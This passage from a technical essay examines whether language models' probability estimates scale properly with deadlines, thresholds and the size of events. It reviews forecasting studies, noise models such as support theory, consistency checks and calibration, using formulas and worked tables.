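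Preferences complicate all of these tests, because a household may care little about distant rivers and a proposer may have reasons to offer a smaller share. Questions of fact avoid this problem. If a model estimates the number of dentists in each of Germany's sixteen states and, in separate prompts, the number in Germany, the state estimates should add up to the national one. A model that expressed only an impression of "quite a lot" would give state figures that were too large, a national figure that was too small, or both. The test should use quantities that the model has not memorised, because it may have memorised the national total but have to guess the state figures.

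A literature search found no study that asks models for factual totals for both a part and the whole. Research on counting comes closest. *NumerosityVLM* (2026) tested how well models count objects in pictures. The stronger models were right 95 per cent of the time for one to four objects, 86 per cent for five to twenty, and 52 per cent for twenty to a hundred. Above 50 objects, all the models undercounted on average. Underestimating large groups would make the parts add up to more than the whole, but these undercounts may come from how the models process images rather than how they estimate totals.

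Attitudes can also influence factual estimates. In *Value Leakage* (2026), models estimated quantities after reading that a donation would go to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. The study concludes that the models' values shaped their answers, even though the quantity was the same whichever cause stood to gain.

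## Forecasts over longer periods and at higher thresholds

In early 2012, the psychologist Barbara Mellers had forecasters estimate the chance that Bashar al-Assad's regime in Syria would fall. Forecasters in one randomly chosen group estimated it for the next three months, and those in another for the next six. This is a quantity design in which the length of the period is the scope. It avoids a difficulty with prices, because the chance that a regime falls doesn't depend on what the forecaster wants or can afford.

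Kahneman expected the period to make almost no difference. On his account, people find it hard to judge how much can happen in three months, so they judge the easier question of whether the arguments for the regime's fall outweigh the arguments for its survival, and state that balance as a probability. Ordinary forecasters' answers fitted this prediction, averaging 40 per cent over three months and 41 per cent over six. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, gave 15 per cent and 24 per cent. Each forecaster saw only one version, so the superforecasters can't have adjusted a second answer to fit a first.

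The Assad question is an extreme case. On other questions that Mellers and colleagues tested, ordinary forecasters adjusted their estimates for the length of the period, but too little.

### How much a longer period should add

A simple benchmark assumes a constant hazard, which means that as long as the event has not happened, its chance of happening in the next month is the same every month. If P(t) is the chance that it happens within a period t, the chance that it doesn't is 1 − P(t). The chance that it fails to happen in two such periods in a row is (1 − P(t))², so

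$$P(2t) = 1 - (1 - P(t))^2$$

A forecast of 40 per cent over three months then becomes 1 − 0.6², or 64 per cent, over six. A forecast of 15 per cent becomes 1 − 0.85², or about 28 per cent.

| | Within three months | Within six months | Implied chance in months four to six, if the regime survives the first three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecasters | 40% | 41% | 2% |
| Constant hazard, from 40% | 40% | 64% | 40% |
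| Superforecasters | 15% | 24% | 11% |
| Constant hazard, from 15% | 15% | 28% | 15% |

The ordinary forecasters' answers in the first row are odd because together they imply a 40 per cent chance that the regime falls in one quarter and almost no chance that it falls in the next, as the last column shows.

Scope elasticity is a poor measure here because its correct value depends on how likely the event is to begin with. The superforecasters' answers have an elasticity of 0.68. Under a constant hazard, that is the correct value for someone who starts at 40 per cent, but for someone who starts at 15 per cent the correct value is 0.89.

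### When the hazard is not constant

The superforecasters' six-month estimate of 24 per cent was below 28 per cent, but it may have been right. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a four in five chance that the regime is fairly secure, with a 5 per cent risk of falling each quarter, and a one in five chance that it is crumbling, with a 55 per cent risk. The average risk over the first three months is 15 per cent. A regime that survives the first quarter is more likely to be the secure kind, so the average risk in the second quarter is lower. The risk over the full six months comes to 24 per cent, which matches the superforecasters' estimate.

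This holds generally. If p is the unknown risk per period and E stands for the average over its possible values,

$$E[(1-p)^2] \ge (E[1-p])^2$$

so uncertainty about a constant hazard can only pull the longer forecast below the benchmark. The same argument can even rescue 40 and 41 per cent, but at a price. The forecaster would have to think, for example, that there was a 39 per cent chance that the regime was certain to fall within three months, and that otherwise its risk per quarter was under 2 per cent. Few people can have believed that about Syria in 2012.

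Other events become more likely with time. A treaty that still needs a parliament's approval can't take effect next week, so doubling a short period may more than double the chance. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) wrote hundreds of questions for AI forecasters and noticed that when a question asked whether a large institution's announced plan would happen within three months, the answer was almost always no. For elections and central-bank meetings, by contrast, nearly all the risk falls on one known date.

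Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, show how unevenly an event's risk can be spread over time. Polymarket, a large prediction market, often lists the same question with several deadlines. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, call such a set a deadline ladder. On 21 February 2026, a week before the US struck Iran, the contract for a strike by 28 February cost 20 cents on the dollar, the one for 31 March cost 63 cents and the one for 31 December cost 75 cents. Read as probabilities, these prices imply a daily risk of about 3.1 per cent for the last week of February, 2.5 per cent in March and 0.14 per cent from April to December. If traders had spread the 75 per cent evenly over the whole period, the February contract would have cost 3 cents.

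A forecast can differ from the benchmark and still be right. The benchmark is most useful for showing what a forecaster would have to believe for two answers to be consistent.

### Order and size

A forecaster's probability for an event must never fall when the deadline is later or the threshold is lower. A separate requirement is that the probability must rise by enough.

The difference between the probabilities for two deadlines is the chance that the event happens between them, and the difference between the probabilities for two thresholds is the chance that the quantity lands between them. Suppose a model's forecast for a candidate's winning margin is a normal distribution with a mean of three points and a standard deviation of four. It should give a 69 per cent chance of winning by at least one point and a 31 per cent chance of winning by at least five. If it answers 52 and 50 per cent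 instead, the order is correct, but the answers leave only a 2 per cent chance of a margin between one and five points, the most likely four-point range under its own forecast.

Ordinary forecasters passed the test of order on Assad by one percentage point, and a model that answers 50 per cent to every question would pass too. The test can reveal contradictory forecasts, but it can't distinguish an answer that tracks the scope of the question from one that expresses a general impression of likelihood. Almost everything researchers have measured in models concerns order.

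### Thresholds side by side

Prophet Arena, a benchmark described by Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, takes questions from the prediction market Kalshi and has models forecast the outcomes before anyone knows them. Many of the questions have nested outcomes, such as Bitcoin ending 2026 above $200,000 or above $220,000. Another model arranges these outcomes in a chain from the most demanding to the least, S₁ to S_T, and the chain score is the share of neighbouring pairs in the right order:

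$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1} \mathbf{1}\{P(S_j) \le P(S_{j+1})\}$$

The symbol **1** is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Yang, Mahns and colleagues average the scores over chains and events.

Scores ranged from 0.901 for Grok-3-Mini to 0.999 for GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting. More reasoning seems to help, since GPT-5 scored 0.962 with minimal reasoning and 0.990 with a medium amount. Yang, Mahns and colleagues take the results as evidence of mature logical reasoning.

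Even models that make little use of the thresholds should score high, for three reasons. First, ties count as correct, as they did in the water-quality votes. Second, all the outcomes appear in one prompt, so a model only has to give $220,000 a lower forecast than $200,000. Third, the prompt includes each outcome's current market price. Traders have usually put these prices in the right order already, and the models' forecasts mostly stayed close to them. With that much help, a score of 0.90 is rather poor, since it means one pair in ten was in the wrong order.

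Polymarket's ladders give an idea of how well people do when they can see all the deadlines. Fan and colleagues examined 282 ladders on geopolitical events, with 12,573 daily sets of prices. In only 0.6 per cent of these sets was a contract with a later deadline more than 0.02 cheaper than one with an earlier deadline. This figure isn't directly comparable with a chain score, which counts pairs instead of days and includes reversals of any size. Traders also have an incentive that models lack. If the later contract is cheaper, anyone can buy "yes" on it and "no" on the earlier one for less than a dollar in total, and at least one of the two must pay a dollar. A few alert traders are therefore enough to keep the prices in order, even if most traders neglect the deadline.

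Getting the spacing between prices right is much harder than getting their order right. Fan and colleagues split the information in each ladder into whether the event would happen by the last deadline and when it would happen. They measured the first part against how often such events happen, and the second against a forecast that spreads the market's own probability over the days at a constant hazard. Only about one eighth of the information concerned timing. So although the prices were almost always in order, their improvement on the constant-hazard forecast was fairly small, and that forecast is a reasonable starting point when nothing is known about timing.

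### Related questions in separate prompts

A stricter test puts each version of a question to the model separately, as Mellers did with people. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) ran this test on GPT-5.1, which could search the news. For each question in a standard forecasting benchmark, another model wrote related questions, including some about a chain of events in which each event implies the next. GPT-5.1 researched and answered every question independently.

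Its answers often broke the rules of probability. The average violation of order was 0.0186, or just under two percentage points. This average could come from many tiny reversals or a few large ones, and it leaves out pairs in which the probability rose by too little.

Yuan and colleagues tried methods for repairing the forecasts, and the results give more evidence about where the violations came from. Accuracy here is measured by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if not), so a lower score is better.

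| Method | Change in order violations | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained to reconcile the answers, using the forecaster's reasoning | −83% | −9.3% |
| Average of ten runs of each question | −53% | −6.6% |
| Adjusting the numbers until they are consistent | −100% | −2.8% |
| A model without that training reconciles the answers | −100% | +4.0% |

Averaging ten runs halved the violations, so much of the disorder must have been noise. The forecaster found different articles or reasoned differently each time, and two answers that should have been close together sometimes came out in the wrong order. Such noise can make a model break the order even if it responds to deadlines and thresholds by the right amount on average.

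The untrained model in the last row removed every ordering violation but made the forecasts less accurate. The trained model did better because it was given the reasoning behind each answer. Without that reasoning, its improvement in the Brier score shrank from 9.3 to 2.7 per cent.

### Changing only the deadline

None of these studies repeats the Assad experiment. A literature search found no study that asks a current model the same question with different deadlines in separate prompts and reports how much the probability rises. Yuan and colleagues may already have suitable data, because some of their chains could differ only in the date, but they report only the violations.

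Two other studies come close to testing this. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) asks for probabilities of stock returns on a single trading day two, five and ten years ahead, so a later date doesn't give the event more time to happen. The study measures whether the answers for each date are consistent with one another, and finds about the same small inconsistency at all three horizons (0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077).

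*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) varies a stated time horizon for 30 models, but it records choices between a short-term and a long-term option rather than forecasts. Claude models chose the long-term option in at most 3 per cent of cases at every horizon below ten years, and in 99 per cent at ten years. The study attributes this to a simple cutoff. If a model treated forecasts the same way, it would give nearly the same probability for one year as for five, then a much higher one for ten. An experiment on forecasts would need several deadlines, because a test with only two could miss this jump or make it look like a steep but gradual rise.

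The test would also need events that occur at a known rate. Large earthquakes in a wide region are a good candidate because their long-run rate is fairly steady, so the correct probabilities for one, two and five years can be calculated from it. Each prompt would have to be run many times to average out the noise that Yuan and colleagues found. Political events are closer to what people want forecast, but if the estimates for them barely change with the length of the period, the result is harder to interpret, as the example of the secure and the crumbling regime shows.

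### Telling the model to think about the period

Some developers already assume that models neglect the period, and write prompts to correct it. Bosse and colleagues, who work at the forecasting company FutureSearch, used one such prompt to screen questions that were too easy. It warns that scope insensitivity is a common bias and has the model consider other periods before it answers. For a question about bankruptcy within three months, the model should also estimate the chance over one, two and five years. The prompt adds that someone who says 40 per cent for twelve months might say 10 per cent for three, or 25 per cent if the danger is greatest in the near term. (A constant hazard would give 12 per cent.)

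This imitates what superforecasters may do without being asked, but Bosse and colleagues did not test whether it changes the answers. Their results also cannot show how models respond to deadlines, because all 1,499 questions covered roughly the same ten or eleven weeks. In the main forecasting runs, the models gave average probabilities of 37 to 42 per cent, but only 29 per cent of the events happened. Forecasters would make that error if they overlooked how short eleven weeks is, or if they leaned towards "yes" for any other reason.

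*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested a prompt that told models to divide the time before the deadline into intervals, estimate a probability for each and combine them, "considering how probabilities compound over time". Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 100 questions with and without the prompt. The Brier score improved by 0.008 with it, too little to rule out chance.

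That result provides little evidence about scope. All the questions resolved within weeks, and some asked whether a temperature or an interest rate would be higher on 15 December than on 8 December. Splitting the week into days doesn't help answer a question like that. The models are also two years old.

Splitting a period into shorter intervals can magnify small errors. A model that gives an event a 3 per cent chance each month arrives at 31 per cent for a year, while one that gives it 5 per cent arrives at 46 per cent. Few forecasters can tell a monthly risk of 3 per cent from one of 5 per cent, yet the yearly estimates differ by 15 percentage points. The prompt correctly makes the answer depend on the length of the period, but it does not make the monthly estimate more accurate.

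### Too much response to the horizon

Models can make the opposite error when they forecast a growing quantity. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) gave models the first part of a series of numbers and asked them to forecast several later points in the series. For each point they asked for five figures, from one the outcome should fall below 10 per cent of the time to one it should fall below 90 per cent of the time.

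In one experiment, models forecast the course of simulated epidemics. They saw 60 unlabelled steps of accelerating growth and forecast up to 210 steps further. In the simulation, a public-health measure then slowed transmission and cases fell. More capable models made worse forecasts (the rank correlation between forecast quality and a general capability index was −0.62). When the growth was linear and followed by the same kind of sudden drop, more capable models made better forecasts (a correlation of 0.61), so the drop alone doesn't explain the failure.

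Over a long period, failing to predict a crash causes a much larger error when growth is exponential than when it is linear. A quantity that starts at 600 and rises by 10 per step reaches 2,700 after 210 steps, while one that doubles every ten steps becomes about two million times larger. More capable models were better at recognising accelerating growth and extrapolated it further. Their highest figures rose steeply as the forecast period lengthened, while their lowest stayed about the same.

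Merrill and colleagues found the same pattern in real data on COVID-19, American house prices and hyperinflation. They chose those episodes because the trend broke, which puts forecasters who extend trends at a disadvantage. Their measles data are more convincing because they cover every usable season in American states from 1928 to 1962. More capable models made better measles forecasts two weeks ahead (a correlation of 0.64) but worse ones twenty weeks ahead (−0.41). The true twenty-week correlation could be close to zero.

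These forecasts are hard to describe as expressions of an attitude, because they depend heavily on the horizon. But the models seem to have applied a rule for continuing a curve, without accounting for how long the growth could last. Naming the country and start date reversed the pattern for COVID-19 but had no effect for hyperinflation. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices from the 1980s, it wrote that a currency reform might stabilise them but still followed the trend, and its middle estimates were about seven million times too high.

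Questions with a single threshold can hide errors of this kind. If a model must say whether cases will exceed today's level, it gives much the same probability whether it expects them to grow tenfold or a millionfold. Merrill and colleagues therefore used a score that adds up the squared errors over every possible threshold z:

$$\text{CRPS} = \int \left(F(z) - \mathbf{1}[z \ge y]\right)^2 dz$$

The score compares the probability a model gives to outcomes at or below each threshold with what happened. A model that gives a 10 per cent chance to an absurdly high level worsens its score at every threshold between the real outcome and that level. On questions about a simulated strategy game, more capable models did worse by this score at the longest horizon (a correlation of −0.42), but better on yes-or-no questions with one threshold (0.45).

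## Whether the probabilities of the parts add up

In the third quarter of 2024, Metaculus, a website that runs forecasting tournaments, used questions about two thresholds and the range between them to compare AI systems with people. One set of questions concerned the total value of all cryptocurrencies on 29 September. Separate questions asked whether it would be above $1.5 trillion, whether it would be above $2 trillion, and whether it would be above $1.5 trillion but no higher than $2 trillion. Any value above $1.5 trillion falls into one of the other two ranges, so consistent answers satisfy

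$$P(\text{above 1.5}) = P(\text{above 2}) + P(\text{between 1.5 and 2})$$

This is the adding-up test that economists use on prices, without the complications of limited income and substitution.

On questions of this kind, the median forecasts of ten professional forecasters for the parts summed to 1.02 times their forecast for the whole. For the median of the nine best bots the ratio was 1.24, and most single bots did considerably worse. At a ratio of 1.24, a bot that gives the whole a probability of 50 per cent gives the two parts a total of 62 per cent.

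Metaculus counts this as scope neglect. That makes sense if a bot finds each range fairly plausible and gives a number that expresses this, because the narrow range then gets nearly as high a probability as the wide one that contains it. But other processes produce the same excess, as the arithmetic below shows. The bots date from the time of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so we can't use the 1.24 to judge current models.

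Phil Godzin, a software engineer, won the next quarter's tournament with a bot that addressed the problem by having a model sort related questions into groups and then forecast each group in one batch. Metaculus had split many multiple-choice questions into separate yes-or-no questions, and in the previous quarter the bots' probabilities for the options of one question had often summed to more than 150 per cent. Godzin suspects that the grouping explains much of the win, but nobody tested its effect separately, and the bot also used two news services and averaged several runs of two models. The following tournament posed multiple-choice questions directly, in a format that forces the probabilities to sum to one.

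### One event under several descriptions

People fail the same test by about as much as the bots did. In one experiment, participants estimated the probability that a death in the United States was from cancer (18 per cent), a heart attack (22 per cent) or any other natural cause (33 per cent). These estimates add up to 73 per cent, which is 1.26 times the 58 per cent that other participants gave for natural causes as a whole.

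Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explained such results by proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions and not to events. Each description has some amount of support, s, which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability that A is true and not B is

$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}$$

Unpacking a description into its parts usually raises its support, because "cancer, a heart attack or another natural cause" brings more to mind than "a natural cause". Suppose three candidates in an election each have a support of 1. Someone who judges one of them compares that candidate with "one of the others". If this vague description has a support of 1.5 instead of 2, the candidate gets 1/2.5, or 40 per cent. All three get 40 per cent, so the total is 120 per cent. With only two candidates, nothing is lumped together, so both judgments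 have the same denominator and the total is exactly 100 per cent.

Support theory is closely related to the attitude account. Support is the strength of an impression, and the number of cases a description covers affects support only to the extent that the description brings those cases to mind.

The prediction about two candidates also means that a model can pass the simplest consistency check, whether its probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 100%, while only expressing impressions. If rain seems "likely", a dry day seems "unlikely", and the numbers that go with those two words add up to roughly 100%. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) compared the numbers that language models attach to such words with the numbers people gave in a survey. The models' numbers for opposites like "probable" and "improbable" came closer to adding up to 100% than people's did.

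### Noise that pulls answers towards the middle

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, argue that people do follow probability theory, but with a noisy memory. Imagine that someone estimates the chance of rain by counting remembered days with rain, and misreads each day with a small probability d. That person counts a share 1 − d of the rainy days and, by mistake, a share d of the dry ones. If it rained on a share P of the days, the average answer is

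$$(1-d)P + d(1-P) = (1-2d)P + d$$

The average estimate is correct for an event with a probability of 0.5, too high for rarer events and too low for more common ones. With d = 0.12, the average estimate is 0.20 for an event with a probability of 0.10 and 0.80 for one with a probability of 0.90.

This is enough to produce the bots' result on the cryptocurrency questions. For example, the right probabilities might be 0.5 for the whole and 0.2 and 0.3 for the parts.

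| | Right probability | Average answer with d = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| Above $1.5 trillion | 0.50 | 0.76 × 0.50 + 0.12 = 0.500 |
| Above $2 trillion | 0.20 | 0.76 × 0.20 + 0.12 = 0.272 |
| Between the two | 0.30 | 0.76 × 0.30 + 0.12 = 0.348 |

The parts sum to 0.62, which is 1.24 times the whole. The excess arises because each part brings its own d into the sum and the whole has only one. With n parts the excess is (n − 1)d, so the ratio is

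$$1 + \frac{(n-1)\,d}{(1-2d)P + d}$$

The same d gives a ratio of 1.44 when the whole's probability is 0.2 and 1.16 when it is 0.8. A ratio is therefore a poor measure of the size of the error unless one knows how likely the wholes were.

For a statement and its negation, the two errors cancel:

$$(1-2d)P + d + (1-2d)(1-P) + d = 1$$

The noise model therefore makes the same predictions about sums as support theory. Costello and Watts consider their model better in one respect: it derives the result that estimates for an event and its complement sum to one on average, whereas support theory has to assume that they sum to one.

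A related model, the Bayesian sampler, puts caution in the place of misreading. The judge draws N cases from memory or imagination and combines the count with a prior belief of strength β, centred on 0.5. The average answer is

$$\frac{N}{N+2\beta}\,P + \frac{\beta}{N+2\beta}$$

which is the same straight line with d = β/(N + 2β). Six cases and a β of 1 give d = 0.125. Such a judge is no worse at probability than anyone else and simply has little evidence.

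Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, looked for these patterns in GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two LLaMA-2 models. They asked about 24 pairs of events, such as a rainy day and a cold day in England, and combined the answers into expressions that equal zero if the probabilities are coherent. The deviations from zero grew with the surplus of plus signs over minus signs in the expression, as they do in people and as they would if every answer contained the same extra d. Repeated answers to one question also varied most when their average was near the middle of the scale. The Bayesian sampler predicts this, but Zhu and Griffiths don't think their data distinguish between the two models of judgment.

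A respondent who answers 0.5 to everything produces much the same deviations. In the formula, this is the case d = 0.5, where the slope 1 − 2d is zero and the answer no longer depends on the event. So d measures how weakly the answers depend on probability, and it can be large because of noise or caution, or because the respondent never considered the size of the event.

A bias towards "yes" would also inflate the sums. If a bot adds 12 percentage points to every answer, the whole rises by 12 points and the sum of its two parts by 24, so for a whole reported at 50 per cent the ratio is again 1.24. The Metaculus bots had such a bias, since events they rated at 29 per cent happened only 12 per cent of the time. Their estimates were also closer to 50 per cent than the professionals' were, which is what noise would produce. Both causes may have contributed, but we can't tell from the ratio how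 much each did.

### Three labels that sum to 1.14 or to 0.71

The data in *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) allow a finer test. They come from Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns a probability instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model. Each of the 160 items had exactly three possible labels, for example that one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each label, the models judged in separate requests whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied.

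Jev's three probabilities summed to 1.14 on average and to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 items. For Qwen, Li and colleagues compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first token of the answer, and by this measure the probabilities of the three labels summed to only 0.71.

Exactly one of the three labels applies to each item, so coherent answers must average one third for single labels and two thirds for their complements, whichever label is right. We can therefore check the noise formula on each form of question. Jev's total of 1.14 implies d = 0.14.

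| Form of the question | Coherent average | Noise with d = 0.14 | Jev | Qwen, first token | Qwen, written probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The label is X | 0.333 | 0.380 | 0.380 | 0.238 | 0.342 |
| The label is Y or Z | 0.667 | 0.620 | 0.624 | 0.435 | not asked |
| The label is not X | 0.667 | 0.620 | 0.674 | 0.498 | 0.713 |

The formula reproduces Jev's first row by construction. It predicts the second row to within half a point, but fails on the third. "Not X" describes the same event as "Y or Z", so under the formula both should get the same answer, but "not X" gets five points more. The description therefore affects the answer, but support theory predicts that unpacking "not X" into "Y or Z" will raise it, and in both models the answer fell.

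Qwen's total of 0.71 fits neither theory, since both predict a total above one. Its first-token probabilities are too low for every form of question, which suggests a lean towards the word "no". In 196 of 480 cases it gave less than 50 per cent both to a statement and to its negation. Its written probabilities show no such lean. They imply an average total of 1.03 for the three labels, with about 0.91 for the sentence pairs and 1.22 for a set of medical research questions. The same model's probabilities can thus add up to too little or too much, depending on the subject and on how the probabilities are obtained.

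When Li and colleagues repeated each request to Jev, the answers differed by only about one percentage point. This variation is far smaller than the excess and is not what "noise" means here. The model of Costello and Watts allows for such steady answers, because with m remembered cases the variance of the answer is d(1 − d)/m. A large memory makes the variance small but leaves the pull towards the middle unchanged. Jev's steadiness would correspond to a memory of roughly a thousand cases. The fit supports the straight line but not the memory explanation behind it, because nothing suggests that Jev counts cases.

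*Dutch Books for Language Models* found the same steadiness in GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The model gave the same answer on all five passes 95 per cent of the time, and averaging the passes removed little of its inconsistency. Averaging halved the order violations of the GPT-5.1 forecaster that Yuan and colleagues tested, but that forecaster did new research for every answer.

### Checks on a whole set of answers

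Adding up is one of many consistency checks. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested models of that time on ten of them, including the rule that the chance of "P or Q" equals the chance of P plus the chance of "Q but not P". Forecasters with more consistent answers also tended to be more accurate, although results on some checks were only weakly related to accuracy. Consistent answers can still be uninformative. In the test with three labels, a model that always answered one third for a single label and two thirds for a complement would pass every check, but its answers would give no information about any item.

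The study of GPT-OSS-120B replaces separate checks with one figure for a whole set of answers. A Dutch book is a set of bets at someone's stated odds that makes that person lose whatever happens, and one exists exactly when the odds contradict one another. The guaranteed profit per dollar staked has a second meaning that is easier to interpret. It equals the largest change to any single answer in the smallest repair that makes all of them consistent:

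$$\ell = \min_{\pi}\ \max_i\ |\,p_i - \pi_i\,|$$

where p is the model's set of answers and π runs over all consistent sets.

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, fifteen models gave probabilities for 14 events built from four ranges of a stock's next-day return. The average ℓ was 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, the worst model, which means that at least one of Mistral's answers in a typical set was wrong by about 20 percentage points. The inconsistencies ran in both directions. In one case, GPT-OSS-120B gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 but gave the combined range 0.8167, which is more than their sum of 0.7833. Nearly all of its inconsistency disappeared when all 14 events were in a single prompt.

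The same advantage may have helped GPT-5 in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026). Shortly before the 2020 American election, people judged how likely Biden and Trump were to win certain states and combinations of states, and GPT-5 later answered the same questions. Two states have four possible combinations of winners, whose probabilities should add up to 1. GPT-5's totals were off by 0.001 on average, and people's by 1.25. Noise can hardly account for the human figure, because even d = 0.5 would make each of the four answers 0.5 and their total 2, which is only 1 too high.

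However, GPT-5 could see its last seven answers and could have worked out a missing probability by subtraction. Although its totals were perfect, it still made errors in reasoning about the events, giving a combination a higher probability than one of its components in 18.8 per cent of cases.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, kept every answer out of sight of the others. Seven frontier models judged, for example, whether a textile plant would close, given reports from newspapers that might be careful or careless. They also judged in separate prompts how likely it was that one newspaper was careful, and how likely the closure was in either case. By the law of total probability, the pieces have to combine into the direct answer:

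$$P(X) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(X \mid z) = 0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 = 0.307$$

The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the probabilities implied by their estimates of the parts by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, respectively. On the log-odds scale that Potash uses, the gap for Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, was about three times as large as Opus 5.5's. Models that wrote more reasoning were not more consistent. The two most consistent models used 400 to 500 tokens per answer, while three of the less consistent ones used 4,400 to 7,200.

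These results are good, but the test would mostly miss the kind of error that could explain the Metaculus figure. If every answer about the textile plant contained noise with d = 0.12, the direct answer would be 35.3 per cent and the pieces would combine to 34.2, a gap of about one point. The noise pulls both figures towards the middle by nearly the same amount, so most of its effect cancels when they are compared. Potash also reports that the probabilities of the hidden states summed to one, with a typical error of at most 0.02. But most of the hidden variables had only two states, and the probabilities of two complementary states should sum to about one under every theory discussed here.

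The puzzles that stated every probability are better evidence against a general pull. All seven models solved the simpler ones too accurately for d to be 0.12. Gaps between the direct answers and those implied by the parts appeared when the prompt said "usually" or "most" and the claim had several linked parts. On those items, Gemini 3.8 Flash's direct answers were well below what its estimates for the parts implied, and DeepSeek V4-Pro's were above. If both models had a habit of mistaking impressions for probabilities, their answers would more likely have shifted in the same direction.

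Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to separate contradictions that persist from those that depend on the phrasing. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equally large gaps on average. Averaging over the wordings removed most of GLM's gaps but not Gemini's, so taking more samples would help GLM but do little for Gemini.

### When the whole gets less than its best part

When the probabilities don't add up, at least one of them is wrong. This doesn't show that an attitude is the cause, because noise, caution and a lean towards "yes" produce the same excess. All three preserve order on average, so a larger event still gets a higher average estimate as long as d is below 0.5.

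An attitude expression need not behave like this. In the account by Kahneman and colleagues, people judge a set by its typical member, and adding a weak member makes the typical one weaker. The larger event can then get the lower number. Take two exclusive events, A with a probability of 40 per cent and B with 5 per cent:

| | Right probability | Noise with d = 0.12 | Lean of 12 points | Average of the parts |
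|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 42% | 52% | 40% |
| B | 5% | 16% | 17% | 5% |
| A or B | 45% | 46% | 57% | 23% |

In the last three columns the parts sum to too much. Only averaging puts "A or B" below A.

Noh, Hong and Kang (2026), in *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A*, found that models answering multiple-choice questions about pictures can give a merged option a lower probability than one of its parts. Asked where a guitar was in relation to a dog, the smallest model gave "upper left" a probability of 98 per cent. When the researchers merged that option with "bottom right", the model gave the merged option 31 per cent and chose "center" instead. Across 3,427 merged options, this model's probability for the merged option was on average 11.5 percentage points below the sum of its parts. In 31 per cent of cases, it was at least 5 points below that of the most probable part alone. An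 average of the parts' probabilities predicted the merged option's probability better than their sum did.

Noise that only pulls answers towards the middle can't turn 98 per cent into 31. Judging by a typical member is one possible explanation. Another is that the options have to share the same 100 per cent, and a model may have learned from multiple-choice tests that an option with "or" in it is rarely the right one. The effect was smaller in the largest model, at 5.4 points.

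The researchers then trained the models to give probabilities that add up. Their method presents each training question with its options merged, split or reordered, and derives the target for every version from a single distribution over the original options. In the smallest model, this cut the average distance between the merged answers and the correct sums from 14.8 to 5.8 points. Ordinary training on the right answers raised accuracy about as much but increased the distance to 19.3. The improvement carried over to phrasings of merged options that were not in the training data. Paleka and colleagues had earlier tried adjusting a forecaster's numbers until they passed certain checks, but this improved neither its results on other checks nor its accuracy. Once developers train for correct sums, though, a correct sum is weaker evidence that a model has weighed the size of an event.

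Another candidate for a decisive measurement is an expression in which noise cancels. Costello and Watts use

$$P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B) - P(A \text{ or } B) = 0$$

Each of the four answers contributes one d, two added and two subtracted, so the d terms cancel and noisy answers should still give zero on average. In two experiments, people's answers gave a result very close to zero, even though the individual answers were biased. A result far from zero would be evidence against noise. But someone who answers both "A and B" and "A or B" with the average of their answers for A and B also gets exactly zero, so that result isn't evidence against an attitude.

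In the election study, GPT-5 overrated "and" in 18.8 per cent of cases and underrated "or" in 18.7 per cent, and the two errors had a correlation of 0.97. Imannezhad and colleagues relate this to a model of judgment based on the mathematics of quantum theory. A simpler explanation follows from the expression above. If it equals zero, the probability given for "and" exceeds that of the less likely event by the same amount that the probability given for "or" falls short of that of the more likely event. GPT-5 seems to have kept the four numbers in balance while getting the combinations wrong. Either averaging or simple subtraction from its earlier answers would produce this pattern.

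To tell an attitude from noise, an experiment needs events of several sizes from at least two subjects, such as earthquakes and heavy rain, with known probabilities and one question per prompt. The researchers would choose earthquake magnitudes and amounts of rain that occur in 5, 20 and 45 per cent of years, and plot each answer against the true probability. Under noise or caution, the points for both subjects lie on one line with a slope of 1 − 2d. If the answers express an attitude, each subject has its own nearly flat line, and the more alarming subject gets the higher number at the same probability.

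## What calibration shows and what it leaves open

For most forecasts, people can learn whether the event happened but not what the right probability was, so researchers judge many forecasts together. A forecaster is calibrated if about 30 per cent of the events given a 30 per cent probability happen, and likewise for every other probability. Discrimination is the average probability a forecaster gives to events that happen, minus the average for events that don't.

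The Brier score, the average squared error of the forecasts, depends on both. Suppose a forecaster uses several levels of probability. Level f_k covers a share w_k of the questions, events at that level happen at a rate o_k, and the rate over all questions is ō. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_k w_k (f_k - o_k)^2 \;-\; \sum_k w_k (o_k - \bar{o})^2 \;+\; \bar{o}(1-\bar{o})$$

The first term is the calibration error. The second lowers (improves) the score of a forecaster who sorts questions into groups with different rates. The third depends only on the questions.

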